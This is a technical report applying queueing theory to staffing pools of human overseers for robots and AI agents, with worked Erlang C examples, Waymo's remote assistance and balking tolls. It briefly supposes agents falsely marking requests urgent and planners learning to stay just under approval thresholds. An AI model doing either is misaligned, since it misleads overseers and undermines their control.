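# Human overseers shared by robots and AI agents: what queueing theory predicts about requests for help, and where it fails

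## Robots, agents and the people they ask for help

Many robots and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own) work under people who step in only when a machine asks. A robot boat with a failing battery may call its operator, and a coding agent may need someone to clarify an instruction. In this report, a request is any such call for a human answer, approval or intervention, an overseer is a person who handles requests, and a pool is a group of overseers who share one waiting line. This arrangement saves labour because most of the machines need nothing at any given moment, but it also means that requests sometimes wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives methods for estimating those waits, deciding how many overseers to employ and choosing which request to handle first. Its standard models describe telephone callers and shop customers fairly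 well, and robots well enough that roboticists borrowed them, but they describe AI agents less well.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) illustrate the problem with two agents working for the same person in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One is writing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone determines when each day ends. The other is writing a checkout and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped, and the person can answer only one question at a time, so the agent answered second waits longer because the other one asked. The extra delay that one more request imposes on the others is called a congestion cost.

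Stopping is one of several things an agent can do at that point. The agent with the sales report could assume head-office time and carry on, risking a figure that is wrong every day. In queueing theory this is called balking, which means deciding not to join a line after seeing or expecting one. The agent could also ask and wait, or ask and meanwhile work on the parts of the report that do not depend on the time zone. Or it could look for the answer in the project's tests or history of reported issues.

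Wang and colleagues work through a similar choice for a procurement manager whose agents each handle one purchase. One agent does not know the longest delivery time the manager will accept. Searching the records of earlier orders might spare the manager an interruption, but it takes time that the agent could spend comparing supplier prices, and it may turn up nothing. A question can take the manager's attention twice, once when the notification arrives and again when the manager answers, so the model assigns a separate penalty to each, as well as penalties for each search and each period of delay. The model does not let agents guess. A task finishes only after a search or the manager has supplied the missing fact, and both sources are always right. In practice, a wrong guess about a time zone may do little harm if someone will soon notice and correct it, but a wrong guess about a payment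 may do more.

It is less clear how often people are in this position. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex use, counted how many agents each user had running at once in the week before June 11, 2026. Among users at OpenAI itself, 28.6% had five or more at some point, and only 10.7% never ran more than one. Outside the company, a user's agents seldom ran at the same time. The OpenAI figures are weekly peaks among staff of the company that makes the tool, so they reflect heavy use better than typical use. They also do not show how often two agents needed the user in the same minute.

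Some guidance already treats reviewers as a limited resource. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with separate limits by level of risk and by period. Someone still has to work out what those limits should be. The guidance also advises organisations to track approvals per hour and the age of the approval queue, and to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers when the load passes the limit.

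### How the overseer became a server

In queueing theory, a server is a person or thing that does work, and a job is one unit of work that arrives for it. Engineers applied the theory to human operators well before they applied it to robots. Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, a progress report to NASA, described a pilot and an onboard computer as a priority queue with two "very different and imperfect servers". Chu and Rouse, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, then tested such a system on a flight simulator. The jobs were events in six aircraft subsystems, such as the engines and the fuel supply, and the pilot handled each by working through a checklist. The computer joined in when enough events had piled up. This is a threshold rule, which acts only when some quantity is on one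 side of a cutoff.

Chu and Rouse's pilots still had to find the events by scanning a row of dials. In early work on robot teams, the operator also had to notice when a robot needed attention. The operator would work with one robot until it was performing well, neglect it until its performance fell below some lower level, and then come back to it.

Robots that could report their own faults removed much of that watching, and roboticists worked with the queueing model from about 2011 to 2014. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, gave simulated search-and-rescue robots alarms for their own failures. Operators who could see all the alarms detected failures faster than operators without alarms, but they searched no more ground and found no more victims. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*,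 explicitly described the operator as a server and the robots requesting help as jobs, then compared ways of showing operators the queue.

Xu, Dai and Sycara (2010), in *Service Level Differentiation in Multi-Robot Teams*, modelled a queueing trade-off in which a long session with one robot keeps the others waiting but lets that robot go longer without help afterwards. Dai and Sycara (2011), in *A game theoretic queuing approach to self-assessment in human-robot interaction systems*, added operators of unequal skill and tasks of unequal difficulty. Work on pooling operators dates from the same period. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, compared two ways for a pair of operators to supervise 24 robots. In some pairs each operator had 12 robots, and in others both operators shared all 24 and served whichever robot needed them.

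These operators also had work other than answering requests. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, reviews experiments in which the operators' main task was to find victims in the robots' camera pictures, and freeing a stuck robot came second. The analogy with servers in a queue should hold better for a pool of people whose whole job is to answer requests.

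Raeissi (2018), in *Modeling Supervisory Control in Multi-Robot Applications*, studied teams of five to twenty-five boats that monitor water quality under one or a few operators. Raeissi objected that earlier queueing models of robot teams kept every robot in line until the operator reached it, so the line could grow indefinitely while boats sat idle. Raeissi instead let boats balk, which means declining to join the line. A boat that balks may fail at its task, and its teammates then take over its work.

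### A pool of three overseers

Suppose 40 agents share a pool of three overseers. Each agent sends one request an hour on average, so the arrival rate, λ, is 40 requests an hour. An answer takes 4 minutes on average, so the service rate, μ, is 15 an hour for each busy overseer. If requests came exactly 90 seconds apart and every answer took exactly 4 minutes, an overseer would be free whenever a request arrived, and no agent would wait. With this much capacity, agents wait only because the gaps between requests and the answer times vary, and the classical models describe that variation with two assumptions.

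The first concerns arrivals. Requests form a Poisson process if any short interval is as likely to contain one as any other interval of the same length, whatever has happened before. The probability of exactly k requests in a time t is then

P(k) = e^(−λt) (λt)^k / k!

Independent Poisson streams combine into another Poisson stream, so 40 agents that each make one request an hour together produce a Poisson stream of 40 an hour. The pool receives an average of 2.67 requests every four minutes. But about 7% of four-minute periods have no requests, and about 5% have six or more, which is at least twice as many as three busy overseers finish on average in that time.

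In the simplest models, service times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that an answer takes longer than t is e^(−μt). With a mean of 4 minutes, half of all answers take less than 2.8 minutes and one in twenty takes more than 12. The distribution is memoryless, which means that an overseer who has already spent ten minutes on a request still needs another four on average. Modellers assume this more for convenience than because people have been found to work this way, since a request that has already taken ten minutes is probably a hard one.

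Together the two assumptions give the line the Markov property, which means that its future depends only on its present state, not on when the last request came in or how long each overseer has been working on the current one. The state is the number of requests in the system, waiting or in service. New requests arrive at 40 an hour whatever the state. Completions come at 15 an hour when one request is in the system, at 30 when there are two, and at 45 when there are three or more, because all three overseers are busy.

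Queueing theorists call this model M/M/c. The first M stands for memoryless arrivals, the second for memoryless service, and c for the number of servers, who share one line. M/M/1 has a single server. By default, servers take requests in order of arrival, the line has no maximum length, and no request leaves it before being served.

Utilisation, ρ, is the share of the pool's working time that requests take up:

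ρ = λ / (cμ) = 40 / (3 × 15) ≈ 0.89

The requests take an average of 160 minutes of work each hour, and three overseers have 180 minutes available. The line is stable, meaning it does not grow without limit, only if the arrival rate λ is less than the pool's total service rate cμ. Two overseers could answer at most 30 requests an hour, so the backlog would grow by about ten an hour and reach roughly 80 by the end of an eight-hour shift. If the two rates are equal, the pool is at 100% utilisation, and any randomness in arrivals or service makes it fall behind with no spare time to catch up.

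*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, applies the M/M/c model to requests for help, which it calls escalations. It points out that the rule for when an agent must escalate also determines the arrival rate, so a designer has to settle the rule and the staffing together. Its formulas need correcting before reuse, because *SARC* defines the arrival rate per agent but divides it by the combined capacity of all the operators. The rate has to cover all the agents that share the line. For the pool of three, the uncorrected formula would give a utilisation of 1/45, about 2%, when the true figure is 89%.

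Wang and colleagues instead model a single manager who is available in each period with some fixed probability and then answers at most one question. The agents work through a fixed batch of tasks, so the line can never grow longer than the number of tasks, and stability is not an issue. This model suits a person who checks on a few agents between other duties, but a staffed pool with a steady inflow of requests needs a model with λ, μ and c.

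### Little's law

Under Little's law, the average number of requests waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait, whether or not arrivals are Poisson and service times exponential. John Little proved the law in 1961. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof for any period that starts and ends with no requests waiting. Suppose N requests arrive over T hours and spend a total of A hours waiting. The average number waiting is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T, and the average wait is A/N. The product of the last two is A/T. Little explains that the law works because an item standing in line adds to the length of the line and to its own waiting time at the same moment.

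For the pool of three, suppose that requests wait six minutes on average, a figure chosen only for illustration. Six minutes is a tenth of an hour, so on average 40 × 0.1 = 4 requests are waiting. The law also applies to requests in service. At 40 requests an hour and 4 minutes each, an average of 2.67 are in service, which is also the average number of busy overseers. The system therefore holds an average of 6.67 requests. If every agent stops work from the moment it asks until it has its answer, about one agent in six is idle at any time.

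A manager can also use the law to find the average wait without timing any requests. If 40 requests arrive per hour and the dashboard shows ten waiting on average, the average wait is a quarter of an hour. Little notes that the law holds for any order of service and even when the arrival rate changes during the day. It also holds for each class of item separately, so the manager can do the same calculation for urgent requests alone. The arrival rate, λ, must count only the requests that join the line. If a quarter of the agents' requests never reach it because the agents balk, λ is 30, not 40.

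The law only links two unknowns, so a designer needs a model such as M/M/c to predict either one.

### Five assumptions

The simplest models of a pool rest on five assumptions about requests, requesters and overseers. AI agents put each of them under some strain.

1. Requests arrive independently of one another and at a steady rate. Forty agents that all depend on the same outside service may get stuck in the same minute when it fails, and their requests are then correlated: they come together because they have a common cause. A milder departure occurs even on a quiet day, since an agent that has stopped to wait sends no further requests, and arrivals slow down as the line grows.
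2. Each request is a separate job. But a single ruling on time zones could settle the same question for ten agents, and one vague answer could bring the same agent back three times.
3. Requesters wait until an overseer answers, or leave by a fixed rule. They may balk at the start, or renege, which means leaving the line before the answer comes. An agent that goes on searching while it waits, and withdraws its question when it finds the answer, leaves at a moment that depends on its own progress.
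4. What requesters say about urgency is true. A robot with a jammed wheel has little to gain from exaggeration. An agent whose training rewards quick completion might gain a good deal by marking everything urgent, and that would be a strategic request, one made, withheld or labelled for the requester's own gain and not according to need.
5. Overseers work at the same speed and with the same accuracy whatever the load. Chu and Rouse report an earlier simulator experiment in which pilots took about as long over each event when events came faster, but tended to make more wrong entries. A log of service times would have shown nothing amiss.

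## Working out how many overseers are needed

A designer who accepts the five assumptions for now can size a pool in four steps: measure how often requests arrive and how long answers take, compute the load, choose an acceptable wait for the agents, and find the smallest number of overseers that achieves it. The classical formulas give that last number. The measurements must be accurate, because near full load a small error in the arrival rate can greatly change the result.

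### From a log to a load

The arrival rate should come from an hourly log of requests, since a pool of overseers that can handle the daily average may still fall far behind during the busiest hours. The service time runs from when an overseer opens a request until they are free for the next one. It includes reading the agent's work and recording the decision, but not the time the request waited in line.

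The formulas below use the offered load, a = λ/μ, which is the average number of busy overseers. In the running example it is 2.67, so the pool needs at least three people.

One day of logging gives only a rough estimate of the request rate. The expected count over eight hours is 320 requests, and a Poisson count of that size falls within about 36 of its mean on 19 days out of 20. A designer who logs a single day could therefore estimate anything from 36 to 44 requests an hour. By the formulas below, the average wait with three overseers would be 4 minutes at the low end and 57 minutes at the high end. With four overseers, it would range from 43 seconds to 1.8 minutes, which is a good reason to prefer four if there is little data.

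The target wait depends on the consequences of a late answer. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), a study of remotely driven trucks, uses average queueing time as one possible target and finds the lowest ratio of operators to vehicles that meets it. In one scenario, 125 remote operators do the work of 250 drivers. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw (2019) sizes a support centre for driverless vehicles by the probability that demand exceeds its capacity, and lets requests arrive in batches. An average is easier to compute, but it can hide a minority of very long waits.

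### Why the wait grows so quickly

The simplest case is M/M/1, with a single overseer. Let L be the average number of requests in the system, waiting or in service. Because Poisson arrivals are equally likely at any moment, there are on average L requests ahead of a new one. Each needs another 1/μ of the overseer's time on average, even the one in service, because with exponential service times the time remaining doesn't depend on the time already spent. The average wait before service, W_q, is therefore L/μ.

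Little's law gives a second equation, L = λ(W_q + 1/μ), because a request spends W_q in line and 1/μ in service. Putting it into the first gives W_q = ρ(W_q + 1/μ), and so

W_q = (1/μ) × ρ/(1 − ρ)

The overseer is idle for a fraction 1 − ρ of the time, and only this spare time is available for clearing a backlog. Halving it roughly doubles the wait. If each answer takes four minutes, the average wait is 4 minutes at 50% utilisation, 16 at 80%, 36 at 90% and 76 at 95%. If an overseer is idle for a tenth of the day and a manager fills half of that time by adding agents, the average wait therefore rises by 40 minutes.

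### Three overseers, four or five

For several overseers who share one line, the standard tool is a formula that the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang published in 1917. Erlang C is the probability that an arriving request finds every overseer busy and has to wait:

C = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B), where B = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a)

The terms 1, a, a²/2! and so on are the relative frequencies of having no requests in the system, one, two, and so on up to c − 1. B stands for all the states in which everyone is busy. The average wait is then

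W_q = C / (cμ − λ)

For three overseers, a³/3! is 3.16 and c/(c − a) is 9, so B is 28.4. The other terms add up to 7.2. C is therefore 28.4/35.7, or 0.80. The pool can answer 45 requests an hour and receives 40, so the wait is 0.80/5 of an hour, about 9.6 minutes. The same calculation for larger pools gives:

| Overseers | Utilisation | Requests that wait at all | Average wait | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
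|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 80% | 9.6 minutes | 53% |
| 4 | 67% | 38% | 1.1 minutes | 7% |
| 5 | 53% | 16% | 17 seconds | 1% |

Adding a fourth overseer cuts the average wait by eight and a half minutes, and adding a fifth cuts it by less than another minute. The last column uses the M/M/c formula for the probability of waiting longer than t, which is C × e^(−(cμ−λ)t).

The table gives long-run averages. At 89% utilisation, a pool that starts the day with an empty queue takes several hours to approach them, so a short shift will have better results than the table shows. The table also counts only the overseers on duty at any one time. Keeping four on duty around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week, or 17 employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for breaks and leave.

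### What uneven answer times cost

Answer times may be more uneven than the exponential distribution allows, if most requests need a quick approval and a few need an investigation. For a single overseer, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, handles any distribution of service times:

W_q = (1/μ) × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + V)/2

V is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean. It is 0 if every answer takes equally long and 1 if service times are exponentially distributed, which reduces the formula to the M/M/1 result.

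An overseer who handles a third of the example's requests receives 13.3 an hour and works at 89% utilisation. If every answer takes exactly 4 minutes, the average wait is 16 minutes. If answer times are exponentially distributed with the same mean, the average wait is 32 minutes. If nine in ten answers take 2 minutes and the rest take 22, the mean is still 4 minutes, but V is 2.25 and the average wait rises to 52 minutes.

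This happens because a new request is more likely to arrive during a long answer than during a short one. In the last case, a request that arrives while the overseer is busy waits an average of 6.5 minutes just for the current answer to finish, although the average answer takes four.

No exact formula of this kind exists for several overseers. A common approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by the same factor, (1 + V)/2. For the pool of three with occasional 22-minute investigations, this gives a wait of about 16 minutes instead of 9.6. A designer should therefore log the spread of answer times as well as their mean, and may reduce waits as much by shortening the longest investigations as by hiring.

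### Larger pools and the square-root rule

Suppose the fleet grows to 400 agents and the pool to 30 overseers. Utilisation is still 89%, yet the average wait falls from 9.6 minutes to 31 seconds. Random fluctuations in the number of busy overseers grow only with the square root of the load, so a large pool needs proportionally less slack. Square-root staffing turns this into a rule:

c ≈ a + β√a

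The constant β sets the quality of service. In a large pool, about half of all requests wait when β is 0.5, and about 22% when it is 1. A designer can use the rule to keep the same service level when the fleet size changes, without recalculating Erlang C. Four overseers for 40 agents correspond to a β of 0.82. At the same β, 400 agents need 31 overseers in a single pool, compared with 40 in ten separate pools of four.

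A target for the average wait allows an even smaller pool. By Erlang C, 29 overseers give 400 agents an average wait of just under a minute, slightly better than four overseers give 40. But the 29 are busy 92% of the time and can answer at most 435 requests an hour. If requests rise by a tenth, to 440 an hour, the backlog grows without limit, while the same proportional rise leaves the average wait for the pool of four under two minutes. A large pool is less affected by chance variation, but if the designer uses that advantage to employ fewer overseers per agent, the pool becomes more vulnerable to a wrong estimate of the arrival rate.

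*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's queueing estimate for a pool of overseers supporting all driving in the United States, but warns that such staffing would not be enough if every vehicle needed help at once.

### One shared line or several

By the same arithmetic, one shared line gives a shorter average wait than separate lines. If each of the three overseers has a private line and a third of the agents, the average wait is 32 minutes, compared with 9.6 minutes for the shared line, because one overseer can sit idle while requests queue for another. Smith and Whitt proved in 1981 that pooling always shortens the average wait when arrivals are Poisson and all servers have the same exponential service times.

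Pooling can increase the average wait if some requests take much longer than others. Imagine two overseers, each busy 80% of the time. One handles only two-minute approvals, the other only twenty-minute investigations. With separate lines, approvals wait 4 minutes on average and investigations 40. Because approvals are ten times as common, the average over all requests is 7.3 minutes. If the two overseers share a line, both kinds wait about 10 minutes on average. Approvals wait much longer than before because they get stuck behind investigations. A designer with such a mixture might reserve one overseer for quick approvals.

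In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey tested pooling with 24 two-person teams, each given 24 simulated search-and-rescue robots. In half the teams the two operators shared all the robots, and in the other half each operator had 12. In three 25-minute sessions, the operators watched the robots' camera pictures for victims and marked any victims they found on a map.

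Pooling made no significant difference to the number of victims found or missed, or to errors. Operators in pooled teams reported less effort and frustration than those in divided teams, and the more heavily loaded member of each pooled team reported less workload than their counterpart in divided teams. Pooled teams also talked for about three minutes a session, compared with less than one minute for divided teams. Lewis and colleagues' earlier comparison, also with 24 robots, found similar performance and slightly lower workload with pooling.

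This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because no robot in the experiment asked for help. Operators had to spot victims in 12 or 24 small pictures, so they could miss a "request" even when they were free. The victims were also spread evenly between the two halves of the fleet, so there was little imbalance for pooling to correct.

Gao and colleagues then built a simulation that reproduced the results and varied conditions the experiment had held fixed. When victims appeared mostly in one half of the fleet, divided teams overloaded one operator while pooled teams shared the work. When one operator became much slower, that operator was busy about three times as long as the other in divided teams but only 1.5 times as long in pooled ones. Pooling also made it easier for one operator to slack. When the load was even and one operator was lazy, divided teams balanced the work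 better. Gao and colleagues concluded that the help pooled operators give each other matters only when the load is uneven.

Some pooled pairs in the experiment divided the robots between themselves anyway, by number or by area, and changed the division as they went. This saved them from discussing every robot. For AI agents, software can assign each request to the next free overseer, so the overseers don't need to discuss who will take it. But an overseer who receives a request from an unfamiliar project may need longer to answer it.

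### How many robots one person can serve

Roboticists usually ask the staffing question the other way round. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can serve, and the basic estimate is

fan-out = 1 + (time a robot works unaided) / (time it needs from a person)

If an agent works for an hour between requests and then needs four minutes of help, the fan-out (the number of agents one person can oversee) is 1 + 60/4 = 16. Forty agents would then need 2.5 people, or three in practice.

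The fan-out estimate assumes that each robot asks for help just as the person finishes with another. With random timing, one overseer and 16 such agents would leave about three agents stopped at any time, and each request would wait about 11 minutes, even though the overseer would be free 14% of the time. Fan-out is an upper limit on fleet size, and a designer who wants short waits should stay well below it.

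*Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same formula as a lower limit on fleet size. Its robot arms plan the easy parts of a task themselves and queue for a person to demonstrate the hard parts, such as inserting a coffee pod, so that the robots can learn from the demonstrations. Because the person's time is scarce and a robot can wait with little harm, the fleet should be large enough to keep the person busy. That takes at least 1 + R_H/R_T robots, where R_H is the rate at which the person completes segments and R_T is the rate at which each robot reaches the next one. If the person works only part of the time, the ratio shrinks in proportion, because the queue refills during breaks. With the running example's rates, the formula again gives 16. A system that collects training data should have at least that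 many robots per person, whereas one in which delays do serious harm should have fewer.

The waits for 16 agents come from a finite-source model, in which a fixed number of robots either work or wait, and a waiting robot sends no new requests. Gao and colleagues built the same rule into their simulation by allowing each source only one open event at a time, a limit that M/M/c doesn't have.

If each agent sends one request per hour of work, the finite-source model gives an average wait of 2.8 minutes for the pool of three, compared with 9.6 minutes under M/M/c, because agents waiting for help send no new requests. In the finite-source model, a fourth overseer raises the average number of agents working at any time from 35.9 to 37.1, while M/M/c would suggest a gain of more than five. Whether the extra 1.2 agents' output is worth a salary depends on what the agents produce.

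The finite-source model suits a vehicle that cannot go on without an answer. Waymo, the robotaxi company, told California's utilities regulator that its cars wait for an answer when they ask remote staff about a darkened traffic signal. The model suits an AI agent less well if the agent can put the blocked step aside and carry on, since it may then send more requests before anyone has answered the first. Waiting then hardly slows the arrival of requests, so the M/M/c figure is safer for planning. The log should record requests per hour of working time, because a count per calendar hour already includes any slowdown from waiting, and using it in a finite-source model would subtract that slowdown twice.

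### The escalation rule is a staffing decision

The escalation rule determines the arrival rate, so changing the rule can invalidate a staffing plan. *SARC* gives the example of an agent that places purchase orders and must escalate any order of €50,000 or more. Lowering that threshold would send more orders to people. If this raised requests to a pool of three overseers from 40 to 44 an hour, the average wait would eventually rise from 9.6 to 57 minutes. A single day of logging could, by chance, miss a difference of this size.

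*SARC* compares the average wait with the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo it without mounting costs. In the purchasing example the window is ten minutes, and the system denies any order still undecided by then. Using the average is too lenient, and a better target would limit the share of requests that miss the window. The pool of three overseers passes with an average wait of 9.6 minutes, but Erlang C, which assumes that every request stays in line, predicts that 35% would wait more than ten. Denied requests actually leave the line, which shortens the wait for the rest, but about 6% would still time out. With four overseers, fewer than one in 200 would.

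If requests are denied when they time out, an overloaded pool of overseers blocks legitimate orders instead of letting unchecked ones through, which is a sensible default for payments. Similarly, the trucking company Aurora (2026) wrote that if no remote specialist responds, its self-driving truck performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

If answers come too late, *SARC* recommends, among other things, that the designer "tighten" the escalation rule, but the same section says that tightening the rule raises the number of requests. Escalating earlier gives overseers more time before an action becomes irreversible, but it doesn't shorten the queue. To shorten it, the rule must be narrowed so that fewer actions qualify.

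Another remedy is to tell the agent's planner about the rules so that it avoids actions that would need approval. *SARC* argues that when the line is saturated, a planner that halves the requests helps more than extra operators. For the pool of three, halving the requests cuts the average wait to 26 seconds, which is shorter than with one more overseer (1.1 minutes) but longer than with two more (17 seconds). This comparison assumes that the planner makes fewer requests because it has found acceptable alternatives, not because it has learned to stay just under the approval threshold.

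*SARC* cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as the legal basis for this. The article requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use, and that an overseer can decide not to use the system or can disregard, override or reverse its output. It sets no maximum wait and no number of overseers. *SARC* infers a limit on waiting from the word "effectively", which is reasonable because an overseer who sees a decision too late cannot reverse it. The article may not apply to the purchasing agent, though, because *SARC*'s own list of high-risk categories includes areas such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure but not corporate purchasing.

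The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo runs one of the largest known pools of this kind. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which covered more than four million miles and 400,000 rides a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether the pool is overloaded.

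Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of attention a week, or a little over ten seconds per mile driven. If each request takes 20 seconds, they are busy about 19% of the time when cars request help once every ten miles, and about 94% of the time when cars request it once every two miles. Everything Waymo has published is consistent with either request rate.

Response times don't show how busy the overseers are either. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that a car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. But in a pool of 70 overseers with 20-second answers, even 94% utilisation adds only about three seconds of waiting, because a large pool needs little spare capacity to keep waits short.

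In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their vehicles call on remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office, says all seven refused to disclose it. Aurora replied that the frequency "varies". May Mobility objected that companies do not measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead.

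The number of requests matters a great deal for staffing, and Waymo's letter says that the company tracks requests by city and time of day "to ensure adequate staffing". The same letter argues that the raw number is not material to understanding how well the system performs, since the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers, which may be fair as a point about driving. To work out staffing, an outsider would need that number and also how much of an assistant's time a request takes when the car withdraws it halfway. The 70 assistants are not quite one pool, because Waymo matches each request with someone certified for that type, and a specialist team based in the United States handles collisions and other emergencies. One group could therefore be overloaded while another is idle.

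The ratio is also out of date. Waymo operated in six cities in February and in 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Senator Edward J. Markey has since asked the federal road-safety agency to investigate remote assistance (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*), and his office has announced a bill with reporting requirements (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

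California's legislators considered a fixed ratio instead. According to the California State Assembly's summary, one version of SB 1246 required at least one remote assistant or driver for every five passenger vehicles. The legislature later passed the bill and sent it to the governor, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, published by Senator Dave Cortese's office. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it doesn't account for how often the vehicles request help. Applied to the 40 agents of the running example, it would require eight overseers. If each agent made one request an hour, the overseers would be idle two-thirds of the time. If each made four, the overseers would receive 160 requests an hour but could answer only 120, so the backlog would keep growing.

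## Letting each robot decide whether to join the line

When a pool of overseers falls behind, its designer can hire more overseers or reduce the number of requests. One way to reduce requests is to let each robot look at the line and stay out when it is too long. The standard model of that choice comes from *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969), which addressed a dispute over whether it makes sense to charge people for joining a queue. Naor showed that when customers each decide correctly for themselves, the line is usually longer than is best for them as a group.

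### When joining pays

Naor's model extends the M/M/1 queue with a reward R for each answer and a cost C for each unit of time a robot spends in the system, including service. An arriving robot sees how many requests are already in the system and either joins and stays until it is answered, or balks. Balking has a payoff of zero.

Suppose the robot finds i requests ahead of it. Each needs 1/μ of the overseer's time on average, and so does the robot's own, so the robot expects to spend (i + 1)/μ in the system. Its net benefit from joining is

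R − (i + 1)C/μ

and it joins unless this is negative. The line therefore grows until the system holds n_s requests, where n_s is the largest whole number not above Rμ/C. The robot doesn't have to predict what other robots will do, because nobody who arrives later can get ahead of it.

Suppose there is one overseer and the unit of time is the average time an answer takes, so μ = 1. A robot loses C = 1 for each unit of time it waits, an answer is worth R = 10, and requests arrive at a rate of λ = 0.9. If an answer takes 4 minutes, as in the running example, it is worth 40 minutes of a robot's working time. Robots join until 10 requests are in the system. The robot that makes the tenth request only breaks even, since it expects to lose 40 minutes and gain 40.

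The arrival rate does not appear in Rμ/C, and Naor thought this alone cast serious doubt on the cutoff. A robot that finds nine requests ahead of it will join whether the next request is due in a minute or next week, although it will delay that request if it comes in a minute.

### Deriving the congestion cost

When the overseer answers requests in order of arrival, a newcomer delays only the robots that arrive after it. Some of those will find the line full and leave without an answer. The later robots' combined loss is the newcomer's congestion cost.

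This cost is easiest to work out for a robot at the very end of the line. Suppose a rule closes the line whenever n requests are in the system, and let g be the net benefit that all the robots together receive per unit of time under that rule. Now admit one extra robot when n are already there. Until the overseer finishes a request, the system is over its limit and nobody else can join. After that it holds n requests again, just as it would have without the extra robot, but one service time later. All later robots together lose 1/μ of time on average, which is worth g/μ to them. The extra robot should therefore join only if

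R − (n + 1)C/μ ≥ g/μ

A self-interested robot compares the left side with zero instead.

To find g, note that under a cutoff of n the probability of finding i requests in the system is proportional to ρ^i, for i from 0 to n. The robots earn λR times the share that join, minus C times the average number in the system. For the example, this gives:

| Cutoff | Robots that balk | Average number in the system | Net benefit per unit of time |
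|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 5.38 |
| 3 | 21% | 1.37 | 5.72 |
| 4 | 16% | 1.79 | 5.77 |
| 5 | 13% | 2.19 | 5.67 |
| 7 | 8% | 2.95 | 5.29 |
| 10 | 5% | 3.97 | 4.57 |

With a cutoff of 3, a fourth robot would gain 6 by joining and the others would lose 5.72, so the cutoff should rise to 4. A fifth robot would then gain 5 but the others would lose 5.77, so it should stay out, and the best cutoff is 4.

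*To Queue or Not to Queue*, a book on strategic behaviour in queues, gives a formula that avoids computing g. The best cutoff is the largest n for which

n + (n − 1)ρ + (n − 2)ρ² + … + ρ^(n−1) ≤ Rμ/C

In the example, the left side is 9.05 for n = 4 and 13.14 for n = 5, and the right side is 10. The first term, n, is the robot's own time in the system. With that term alone, the formula would give the self-interested cutoff. The other terms grow with the arrival rate.

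When robots join the line out of self-interest, they thus yield 4.57 per unit of time, although 5.77 is possible. A waiting robot loses 1 per unit of time, so with a single overseer the difference is equivalent to having 1.2 more robots working all the time. Even a crude cutoff of 2, which turns away 30% of requests, does better than letting the robots decide.

The same calculation works for the pool of three, with 40 requests an hour and answers worth 40 minutes each. Self-interested agents join until 30 requests are in the system, but the best cutoff is 9. The difference is equivalent to the work of about 2.2 agents. The calculation uses a fixed arrival rate, so it overstates the gap if waiting agents send no new requests.

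The gap between the two cutoffs widens as the overseer gets busier. For Rμ/C = 10, Naor's calculations put the best cutoff at 9 when ρ is 0.1, 5 when ρ is 0.5 and 2 when ρ is 2, while the self-interested cutoff is always 10. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026), a paper on simulating strategic queues, describes the best cutoff as strictly lower than the self-interested one. That is slightly too strong, because rounding down can make the two equal, as Naor had pointed out. For example, both are 1 when Rμ/C is 1.5.

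The result does not depend on Poisson arrivals. *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* allows any distribution of the gaps between arrivals, as long as the gaps are independent, and also finds that individual and overall optimisation generally differ. Because the gaps must be independent, the model still excludes bursts of requests with a common cause.

### Tolls

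Naor proposed a toll on joining. In the example, any toll above 5 and up to 6 produces the best cutoff: a robot joins when it sees three requests and balks when it sees four. This range includes 5.77, the congestion cost of a robot that joins a system with four requests already in it. The toll does not count as a loss, because whoever collects it can spend it or return it.

For robots, the toll need not involve money. A programmer can subtract 5.5 from the value each robot assigns to joining. Naor also mentioned a second remedy, capping the length of the line, but warned that the rule would need careful explanation because customers would see it as contradicting common sense. A central controller can set the cap from the same congestion cost, which *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) calls a shadow price.

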